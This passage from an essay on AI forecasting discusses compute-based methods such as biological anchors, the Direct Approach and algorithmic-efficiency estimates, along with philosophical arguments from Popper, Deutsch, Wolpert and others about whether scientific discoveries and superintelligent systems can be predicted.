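F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience, which Cotra put at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. N is the number of training examples, which depends on the model's size. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for someone learning to complete a sentence but may take years for someone learning to run a company. Cotra thought a transformative model might have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (adjustable numbers). With one example for each parameter and a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. Cotra was most uncertain about H, for which she considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

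The genome anchor assumes that researchers could find a far more compact design, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), but that each training example would cover years of experience.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
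| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking bioanchors*, which gives the short horizon 15 percent and the long horizon 20 percent. Cotra's own text gives the short horizon 20 percent. It also gives an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute would work, which leaves about 15 percent for the long horizon.

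To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that spending on one training run would level off at 1 percent of the largest country's economy, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. She estimated about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

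### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to forecast AI without comparing it to the brain. *Now this is forecasting*, an introduction to their Direct Approach, describes it as deriving a forecast directly from the prediction error that scaling laws give for a model of a certain size. They connect error in predicting text to the ability to do a job by estimating how long a reader would need to tell a model's writing from a person's.

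A language model learns to predict the next token. Some of its error cannot be eliminated, because human writing is not perfectly predictable. The rest is the reducible error, ε, which shrinks as compute grows.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely a person would be to write each token and how likely the model would be to write it. As she reads something a person wrote, each token is evidence about its author. On average the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a person rises by ε per token. If she starts at even odds and wants to reach odds of R to 1, she therefore needs about ln(R)/ε tokens. Real readers miss most of this evidence. If they are s times slower than the ideal judge, the number of tokens they need is

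K = s × ln(R) / ε.

When K is longer than a scientific paper, a reader who has finished the paper still cannot tell whether a person wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu then assume that a model whose papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's is as competent as the scientist at writing them.

An example with invented figures shows how to calculate the compute required. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has a reducible error of 0.1, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves that error. For odds of 20 to 1, ln(R) is about 3, so the ideal judge needs 3/0.1 = 30 tokens. A human reader who is 50 times slower needs 1,500. Halving the error three times raises the human reader's requirement to 12,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, and takes 100³ times the compute, or 10³¹ FLOP.

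This is an upper bound because a model may be able to do research without writing exactly as researchers do, just as chess programs beat people without playing like them. The bound is also very loose. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an early outline of the approach, takes about 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound with 2022 algorithms, but puts the central estimate at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵.

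People can easily treat bounds like this as forecasts. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reader complained that the approach made assumptions suited to an upper bound but presented the result as an overall view. The author denied this and gave a separate personal estimate of about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which lets users combine the bound with growth trends, also carries a warning that its results are not its authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

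### Why new discoveries can only lower the requirement

Unlike ordinary extrapolations, sufficiency bounds hold even if forecasters cannot foresee future discoveries. The compute an ability requires is the amount used by the known method that needs the least. Discoveries add methods without removing any, so this requirement can fall but not rise. If 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020, it will still be enough in 2035.

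This holds only if the amount really would have been enough. If neuroscientists found that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁸ useful FLOP a second instead of 10¹⁵, the lifetime figure would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, and the earlier figure would never have been a bound. Cotra's evolution figure has a similar weakness, because it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. Cotra notes that simulating the DNA of the simplest ancestors might take more compute than simulating their neurons. The Direct Approach depends on the claim that indistinguishable writing means equal competence, and on a scaling law that would have to hold at a million or more times the compute used to fit it.

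Researchers also need a method for using the compute. Developers have used more than 10²⁴ FLOP on single models for several years, but nobody has written a program that turns this much compute into an adult mind. The lifetime anchor therefore shows at most how much compute some method needs, and researchers may not discover that method for a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes a related objection to the anchors, that a brain and a machine may use computation in entirely different ways. Cotra's evolution anchor comes closer to including a method, because people already know how to program a blind search through designs.

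### Where improvement has to stop

Physical limits restrict effective compute. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, estimates how much further effective compute could grow through better chips, more chips and better software.

For chips, the note uses Landauer's limit, the least energy that thermodynamics allows for erasing a bit of information. The limit permits about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If one low-precision operation erases about ten bits, no ordinary chip can exceed 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Present chips reach about 10¹³, so they could improve about three-million-fold. Epoch AI estimates that current chip technology could provide only the first 200-fold of that improvement.

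The number of chips depends on energy. AI uses perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI 300,000-fold, and capturing all the sun's light would multiply that by another billion.

The software estimate is much weaker. Forethought supposes that a future GPT-6 takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train and gets as much use out of each operation as a brain does. A human lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so training could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Forethought then adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not find the best possible brain. The middle of the resulting range is twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold improvement.

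Altogether this leaves room for effective compute to grow by about 23 factors of ten on Earth. If it grew tenfold a year, it would reach the limit in 23 years, so that trend could not last until 2060. Software alone would reach its limit in about 25 years if it improved threefold a year, and in about 15 if it improved sixfold. These limits are too distant to help with a forecast for 2030. Someone may also find a way around them. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, and engineers could in principle build reversible computers that avoid most erasure.

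### How fast compute and algorithms have improved

Forecasting AI over the next few years requires growth rates, and estimates for training compute agree fairly well. Epoch AI used fourfold a year in 2024, and Sarma and colleagues give four- to sixfold. Genewein and colleagues give 3.75-fold, since hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year and spending grows about 2.5-fold.

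Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. An early study of image recognition found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2018, a little under twofold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite later estimates of about threefold a year for images and similar or higher rates for language. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with a range from onefold (no improvement) to 50-fold.

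Their method shows why the range is so wide. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its methods, b:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

The number k is the gain in capability from more compute when the methods stay the same. Ho and colleagues estimated it from families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes this result a lot. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The last two columns of the table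 are calculated from their figures, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain a year (95% interval) | Growth in effective compute a year | Rise in capability a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 25× | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 20× | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 100× | 0.59 |

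Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate also depends on the choice of models, and rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, when they tracked the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable ones. Their formula does not allow for the possibility that the same improvement saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

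### Three years of effective compute

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 125-fold in three years. Over the same period, algorithmic efficiency grows 27-fold if it grows threefold a year, or 216-fold if it grows sixfold a year. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it would be about 3,400 times as large at the lower rate of algorithmic progress and 27,000 times as large at the higher one.

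The full range from Ho and colleagues makes the forecast almost useless. Over three years, fivefold annual growth in training compute would give a factor of 125 with no algorithmic progress, and about 16 million (125 × 125,000) with fiftyfold algorithmic progress every year. Nearly all of this range comes from algorithmic progress, the part of the forecast that depends on discoveries. Fourfold or sixfold annual growth in compute would change the 125 to 64 or 216, a range of about half an order of magnitude, while the algorithmic estimates span more than five orders of magnitude.

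Most of the range from 1 to 50 reflects uncertainty about what the rate has been, so a forecaster who has measured it wrongly will make the same error in each of the three years. Good and bad years would cancel out if the rate instead jumped across that range from year to year.

In the table, the three values of k imply very different growth in effective compute, from 20- to 100-fold a year, yet almost the same rise in capability. This is because b is the part of the rise in capability that compute does not explain. If k is too low, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high, but each unit of effective compute also adds less capability. Ho and colleagues therefore get a much narrower range by extrapolating capability directly. It has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They convert this trend to METR's time horizon and get 17 weeks for October 2028,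 with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

But the errors cancel only while compute keeps growing at its past rate. If growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the yearly gain in capability would shrink by k × ln(2), which is 0.14 units with the LLaMA 2 value of k and 0.08 with the LLaMA 3.1 value. The forecast would then depend on how much of past progress came from compute and how much from better methods.

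Genewein and colleagues use more cautious figures. They multiply their annual rates for hardware (1.5), spending (2.5) and algorithms (3) to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. That gives a thousandfold increase in three years and a ten-billionfold increase in ten. They stress that the uncertainties in the three rates also compound.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate that if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. A task that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. This forecast requires no new abilities, so a forecaster who expects frontier models to stop improving could still accept it. It does assume that chips and methods will keep improving, but that is a much weaker assumption about discovery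 than the one behind extrapolating a trend in capability. They also note that newer models might need far more compute and that users might insist on using them, for example to defend against cyberattacks.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, thinks forecasters rely too much on trends in what AI can already do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), he accepts that extrapolation often predicts the rate of progress on tasks at which AI has some minimal competence. But it works badly for tasks that AI cannot do at all, because scores on those tasks are near zero and show no useful trend.

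Erdil gives several examples of people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, published a table of what AI could do that left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil sees the same error in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7 percent in ten years. Acemoglu started from studies of which tasks language models could affect and which of those would be worth automating. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for slightly better language models, but he expects AI to gain new abilities.

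Erdil proposes starting forecasts from the human brain. To match it, a machine would need at most 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run, 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. Developers can already provide these for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Deutsch also thinks an idea is missing, and concludes that nobody can say when it will come. Erdil treats finding it as a search that needs a limited amount of computation. He infers from the genome that the algorithm takes up less than 100 megabytes, and from thermodynamics that evolution could have done at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of useful computation.

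He then assumes that the compute needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what people have already spent and 10⁴⁵. If they have spent 10³⁰, there are 15 factors of ten left. He expects total compute to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 and gives a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong.

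The weak step is assuming that every factor of ten is equally likely, which nothing known about brains or algorithms supports. The result is also moderately sensitive to the limits. Erdil allows that people may have used only 10²⁶, which lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 16 percent. With Cotra's 10⁴¹ as the upper limit and 10³⁰ already used, it rises to 27 percent. Erdil thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is well above 10 percent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute to train and run the model.

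### Leaving room for surprise

Forecasters who use these methods try to allow for what their models leave out. Cotra used very wide distributions, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor. She also assigned a 10 percent probability to every anchor being too low, and said that 25 percent would be defensible. She did not go higher because machines already seemed to learn far more efficiently than evolution had. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft, used about as much compute as all the simulated ancestors in her model performed in less than a second, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

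This 10 percent covers only the possibility that transformative AI needs more compute than the anchors imply. Cotra did not set aside a similar amount for a method that needs much less compute than any anchor. However, she expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near future, because of obstacles such as regulation, and to understate it later in the century, when researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the networks of 2020.

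Others adjust the model's answer afterwards. Erdil's halving is a rough but severe version of the previous section's formula for model failure, because it gives human-level AI no chance of arriving by 2030 if the model is wrong. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publish personal forecasts alongside their model's results and adjust them for factors outside the model. This lets readers see how much of a forecast comes from the calculation and how much from judgement. But the judgement is not based on a trend, so it is open to every objection that Narayanan and Kapoor make to subjective probabilities.

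Forecasters can also state the conditions under which a trend should continue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons for a departure from the trends: strict regulation or a change in investors' mood, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems that take over much of AI research. A forecaster could predict that training compute will grow fivefold each year provided that investors keep paying, no government halts large training runs and no war cuts off the supply of chips. Deutsch's prediction about Mars has the same form, since it holds provided nobody moves the planet, but people are much more likely to interfere with chip supplies. If each of the forecaster's three conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding for three years, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 73 percent.

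Sarma and colleagues favour conditional forecasts because they are more useful to governments. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance does not learn whether a particular policy would change that figure. Sarma and colleagues accept that compute trends and scaling laws have some predictive value, but they point out that outsiders have not properly tested the models built on them. Conditions can make such tests harder, because forecasters who may decide afterwards that investors had lost their enthusiasm can blame almost any failure on a broken condition. They therefore have to specify in advance how large a fall in spending would make the forecast no longer apply.

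## Does the logical argument cover rates and ranges, or only the content of discoveries?

Anyone who extends a trend in effective compute assumes that researchers will keep finding better methods at roughly the usual pace, but need not describe them. Whether logic forbids this depends on how broadly one reads Popper's second premise, that nobody can rationally predict how scientific knowledge will grow. The premise may mean only that nobody can predict what people will discover, or it may mean that nobody can predict anything about future discoveries, including how fast they will come. Popper supported the premise with a formal proof about machines that predict themselves and a short argument that anyone who foresees a discovery has already made it.

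### What the self-prediction proofs rule out

Popper's machine failed because it took too long to write out its answer. Later proofs are more general. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proved that no physical computer can always predict, correctly and in time, what any system outside it will do. The result holds even if the computer is infinitely fast, and even if it is given the right answer in advance. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents two theorems about Laplace's demon that do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and that hold even in a universe with finitely many possible states.

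In Wolpert's proof, a computer can fail even when it already has the right answer. He compares the proof to the liar paradox, with two computers in place of one speaker who contradicts himself. In a simplified version, machine A must answer "Will B answer yes?" and machine B must answer "Will A answer no?" A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so exactly one of them is always wrong. The reasoning does not affect their answers to other questions. If each machine also answered 999 ordinary questions correctly, the pair would make one mistake in 2,000 answers.

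*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) shows how to set a trap of this kind for any predictor that follows fixed rules and finishes within a known time. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, reads P, the first binary digit of the forecast, and records the opposite digit, X = 1 − P, so the forecast is wrong. But the experimenter has to build each trap for a particular predictor, and a different predictor with more time could run the same steps and get the right answer.

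*Physical unknowables* starts from Turing's halting problem, as the philosopher Victor Gijsbers does, and argues that nobody can solve the general problem of forecasting a deterministic system that can run any program. No single method works for every program, but anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is "print 5 and stop" will stop. The limit in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* concerns speed, because a universal predictor is too slow for certain tasks, including predicting its own most efficient actions.

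None of these proofs rules out a predictor that is usually right. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. The theorem also applies to people, and few forecasters would dispute Wolpert's statement that human intelligence is "guaranteed to be wrong sometimes".

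Wolpert's theorem rules out infallible memory and infallible general-purpose measuring instruments by the same reasoning that rules out infallible prediction. Nobody concludes from this that thermometers are useless or that studying history is useless. If a guarantee of occasional error made forecasting impossible, it would also make studying the past impossible, and Popper certainly did not believe that.

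A forecaster can still predict a range even in the cases that the proofs construct. In the example of the two light bulbs, the circuit receives the machine's prediction and lights the other bulb. The machine cannot correctly predict which bulb will light, but it can correctly predict that one of them will. A less artificial example comes from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of them are "computationally irreducible", which means that nobody can find out exactly what they will do without running them step by step. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some of these systems become predictable when an observer groups the cells into blocks and ignores the fine detail.

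The traps also work only if the system learns of the forecast and acts against it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that arguments from self-reference do not rule out one person predicting another, because the predictor can seal the prediction in an envelope and let the other person open it afterwards. Popper's answer to this kind of objection was that a forecaster whose work people read belongs to the society she is forecasting. That is true of most AI forecasters, but their forecasts would fail as the machine's did only if researchers read them and reliably did the opposite. A chip company that reads a forecast of fivefold growth in training compute may build more factories or fewer, and how much the forecast changes its plans is an empirical question.

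### Predicting a discovery without making it

*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), a post on a University of Turku blog, describes two versions of the short argument. One is MacIntyre's, which is about concepts. Another post on the blog, *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, applies it to someone predicting general relativity in 1901, who would already have needed Einstein's field equations to specify the theory.

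This is convincing as long as the forecast has to specify the theory. But by 1906, physicists knew that gravity in Newton's theory acts instantly across any distance, and that Einstein's special theory of relativity does not allow this. A physicist could have predicted that somebody would replace Newton's theory, and listed conditions the new theory must meet, without any idea of its equations. He would have been describing a problem, which people can often do long before they have the concepts to solve it.

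The other version, which the blog post traces to the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro, is about evidence. Suppose a theory implies a surprising fact that nobody yet believes. As long as nobody believes the fact, nobody has enough reason to accept the theory, so nobody can predict the fact from it. Once somebody has observed the fact, the theory is well supported, but it is too late for a prediction. The argument works against a forecaster who claims to know that the fact is true, but it has much less force against one who gives the theory a 30 percent chance, because that claim needs less evidence.

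Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* raises a more basic objection, that Popper's conclusion follows from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now. A professor could just as correctly tell his students that they will not know the answers to the questions they do not know the answers to, but this would not show that the examination contains any such questions. Popper's argument likewise does not show that there will be discoveries nobody foresees. The article accepts that there will be, but it infers this from experience, because the past is full of them.

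Popper's first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human affairs. To say anything about the future, he has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and keep having this influence. A critic could fairly call this general claim about the course of history a weak form of historicism. Popper could answer that it is only a conjecture, which later events may refute. But a forecaster may also conjecture that useful discoveries in AI will keep arriving at about the present rate, and events can refute that too.

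It also matters what kind of knowledge a forecaster is trying to foresee. A note in Macdonald's *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) cites a defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that depends on this question. The philosopher Rescher thinks that future knowledge is largely inscrutable today but makes an exception for facts about the past. Experiments are another, partial exception, which the Turku post on unpredictability illustrates with fusion power. People build expensive fusion experiments without knowing how they will turn out, because they have good reason to expect the results to show whether fusion power can be commercially useful. They can foresee that people will have an answer, and they already know the possible answers.

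### The morning of 19 September 1994

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down in the 1630s, so for more than 350 years anyone could have predicted that somebody would prove it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. On 19 September 1994, close to giving up, he took a last look at why his method had failed and suddenly saw how to repair it.

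A follower of Deutsch used this story in an online debate about longtermism. Wiles was better placed than anyone alive to judge how near the solution was, yet he was most discouraged just before he found it. The follower concluded that nobody can estimate how much remains to be discovered, because nobody knows where the end point is. He thought the same was true of AGI, which may be one insight away or depend on several new sciences.

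His opponents answered that unlikely things sometimes happen, and that one low estimate turning out wrong does not show that all such estimates are worthless. Wiles had to decide whether to carry on, which he did, and was not trying to state a probability. One opponent offered the Deutschian a bet on whether a commercial fusion power plant would be running by 2030, with odds of 100 to 1 for whichever side he chose. Someone who had no idea would not care which side he took. The Deutschian admitted that he leaned one way, but said this was a fact about his feelings and gave no information about fusion.

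One opponent mentioned nuclear weapons and guessed that hardly anyone except Einstein could have predicted the breakthrough behind them. The Deutschian replied that Szilard had foreseen these weapons, but only because he already knew the relevant discoveries and the rest was largely engineering. On this view, near-term forecasts succeed because most of the necessary knowledge already exists. This is a sensible account of many successes, but it doesn't quite fit Szilard in 1933, when fission had not yet been discovered and he was looking at beryllium. He succeeded without an important piece of knowledge because he could say what the missing piece had to do.

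The reply also concedes a lot. If forecasts can work when most of the knowledge exists, a forecaster has to judge how much is missing, which is a question of degree that cannot be settled by deduction. One opponent complained that every successful forecast was being reclassified as engineering. If "discovery" means whatever nobody managed to predict, the claim that discoveries are unpredictable is true by definition but uninformative. The classification matters for AI because Genewein and colleagues think algorithmic efficiency has risen mainly through many small improvements, which the Deutschian would probably count as engineering. He could then accept a forecast of their combined effect and still reject one about a new idea on which AGI depends.

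Wiles's experience shows how little anyone can say about a single problem on a single day, but a forecaster can say more about many problems over several years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians solve about 2 percent of the open problems on a certain list each year. The chance that a given problem will be solved within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If the list has 100 problems and the solutions are independent, the forecaster should expect about 18 to be solved, give or take four. She doesn't need to know any of the proofs or which problems will be solved. The weakest part of her forecast is the assumption of independence, because one powerful new method could solve 40 of the problems in a year.

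### Deutsch's extension to probabilities

Deutsch goes further than Popper's argument by denying that anyone can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. The self-prediction proofs do not support this claim, because they concern a predictor that always gives one definite answer. MacIntyre's wheel argument does not support it either, because the statement "there is an 18 percent chance that somebody will prove this theorem by 2036" does not contain a proof.

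Deutsch's own reason is that forecasters leave out possibilities they have not conceived of, as Michelson did in 1894. This is a strong objection to a list of the theories that might replace present physics. It is weaker when the question is whether somebody will have proved a theorem by a given date, since the only answers are yes and no. Unconceived methods still affect the odds, and a forecaster may misjudge those odds, but she can find out whether she does by checking a hundred such forecasts against the results. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, asked how people can study long-range futures in a way that evidence could falsify. A forecast that between 10 and 26 problems out of 100 will be solved is falsifiable, so it meets Popper's own standard for science.

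Deutsch could reply that a good forecasting record is only another trend. Nobody has explained why a forecaster who was calibrated on last decade's problems should be calibrated on the next decade's, and new knowledge may change how people solve problems. Deutsch thinks a well-founded probability requires an explanation of the process that produces the outcome, whereas a Bayesian accepts a record and a judgement about whether conditions have changed.

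Deutsch's rule applies only where new knowledge will affect the outcome "significantly", so anyone using it must first judge how much difference unknown discoveries will make. Deutsch makes such a judgement himself when he predicts where Mars will be in a thousand years on the assumption that nobody will move it. His judgement rests on an explanation and may be a good one, but having made it, he cannot reject every other judgement about the size of an unforeseen effect on logic alone. An AI forecaster who thinks that no discovery before 2030 will let developers train a model with 10³³ FLOP is making the same kind of judgement, with a shorter horizon and less certain premises.

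### Formulas for the rate of novelty

Good and Turing's method assumes a fixed population, but each discovery changes what people can discover next. In 2014, the physicist Francesca Tria and colleagues published a model that allows for this.

An urn starts with N₀ balls, each a different colour. At each step somebody draws a ball, notes its colour, and returns it with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If nobody has drawn that colour before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in colours new to the urn. The new colours represent possibilities that the novelty has opened up, as the wheel opened the way to the watermill.

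Let D be the number of different colours drawn after n steps. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn holds N₀ + νD balls in colours nobody has drawn. The total number of balls is N₀ + ρn + (ν + 1)D. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is the first number divided by the second. When ν is smaller than ρ and n is large, this is close to νD/ρn, and it follows that

D grows in proportion to n^(ν/ρ).

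If ρ is twice ν, the number of novelties grows with the square root of the number of draws. Someone who had seen 60 colours in 1,000 draws could expect about 600 in 100,000, without being able to name the new colours in advance. If ν is larger than ρ, novelties arrive at a steady rate. Tria and colleagues found that novelties became less frequent over time in records of the words in books, the songs people listened to and the pages they edited on Wikipedia.

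The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors have an equation for technology. If M is the number of things people already have, and they make new ones by combining old ones, then

M(next year) = M + α₁M + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + …

Each α is the share of combinations of that size that produce something useful in a year. Suppose only pairs matter and one pair in a thousand produces an invention each year. With 100 things, 4,950 pairs yield about five inventions in a year, an increase of 5 percent. With 1,000 things, 499,500 pairs yield about 500, an increase of 50 percent. The equation therefore gives a long period of slow growth followed by explosive growth.

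Kauffman's view is especially relevant because he also denies that anyone can list the possibilities. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty from a window, and he thinks no list of its uses could ever be complete. He concludes that nobody can give probabilities to particular future inventions. Yet he sees no contradiction in writing an equation for how many there will be, and he is right, because a person can count inventions without describing them.

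The formulas settle only the question of logic. A forecaster still has to estimate ρ, ν and the α's from the past, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they will stay the same. Kauffman's equation also cannot hold for long once the explosion begins, since people would run out of materials and time to try the combinations. Both formulas count a new bottle opener and the transistor as one novelty each, but AI forecasters care about the size of the effect, so they measure algorithmic efficiency or benchmark scores instead of counting papers.

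Any such measure reflects what people value now. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* recounts the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that research can overturn the standards by which people judged whether it was worth doing. Galileo's work conflicted with what scholars of his day accepted. A forecast about a fixed benchmark remains meaningful whatever researchers discover, because the tasks and the scoring rule stay the same. But a discovery may show that the benchmark was measuring the wrong thing, so a forecaster can predict the score correctly and still be mistaken about what mattered.

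### When the discoverer is more capable than the forecaster

All of this assumes that the discoverers are people much like the forecaster. In 1993 the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that machines more intelligent than people would make that assumption false. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

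Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could predict those decisions, they could make the same ones and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

The proof works only if "predict" means predicting every decision. A club player can often foresee a grandmaster's next move, for example when only one capture avoids losing the queen. He is still not a grandmaster, because he would miss the moves that decide the game. Yampolskiy accordingly claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

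Yampolskiy also gives the standard reply to Vinge. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know what moves it would make. If they had, they could have played at that level themselves. But they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes contributors to Arbital, a website about AI safety, who say that as a program becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final outcome.

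Under the usual chess rating system, a player rated d points above her opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With a lead of 400 points, that is about 0.91. The formula contains nothing about openings or endgames, but it does need a record of past games. Deep Blue had lost a match to Kasparov in 1996, and nobody could have been sure of the result before the return match.

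Chess is also a favorable example, because the rules are fixed, the players' aims are known, and a win or draw is at least possible in every game. A research problem may have no solution. No AI system, however capable, will find a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. So a forecaster who knows that a system is brilliant still does not know whether it will find a cheap way to train its successor, because she does not know whether one exists.

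The argument is strongest against a forecaster who tries to limit what such a system can do by listing the methods it might use. The system may succeed with facts people do not know, by a route they would not recognise. An engineer who lists every way he can imagine of training a model on a tenth of the compute, and finds that none works, has shown only that he cannot think of a way to do it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, also quoted by Yampolskiy, suggests ruling things out with the laws of physics. Chemists can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But limits like this depend on people having the laws right, and tenth-century scholars would have been wrong about most of what people could do in the twentieth century.

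Nick Bostrom is more optimistic. He thinks people could use economic theory to predict how competing agents would behave, and could foresee much about the world after superintelligence if they knew its creators' values. But forecasters would then have to predict who those creators will be, what they will want by then, and whether the system will do what they want.

More capable discoverers create an empirical problem for forecasting trends in AI. Vinge's and Yampolskiy's reasoning does not imply that the rate of algorithmic progress is unpredictable in principle. But forecasters have estimated that rate from years in which humans did most of the research. If AI systems take over the work, the pace could change, and the older data would be of little use for predicting it.

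### Max Daniel and Vaden Masrani

Popper accepted conditional predictions, and Daniel built on this when he claimed that forecasting AI and forecasting the climate differ in degree, not in kind. As Masrani summarises his comments, Daniel thought Popper might be right about "prediction" in a technical sense, but not in the everyday sense that matters for decisions. Economic and technological development are unpredictable in Popper's sense, but that doesn't mean people should do nothing about them. Daniel also argued that people cannot set aside the uncertain questions in favour of more predictable ones, because a good forecast of warming by 2100 is of little use if an AI system kills everyone in 2050.

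Masrani answered in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that climate forecasts use laws, while AI forecasts have only trends. His own appendix weakens this contrast. There he relies on the statistician Nate Silver, who notes that the most secure findings of climate science are modest: the greenhouse effect exists, and more greenhouse gas means more warming. Climate scientists have been less confident in detailed long-range forecasts. In a 2008 survey, 94 percent of them agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19 percent thought that computer models did a good job of predicting sea levels 50 years ahead.

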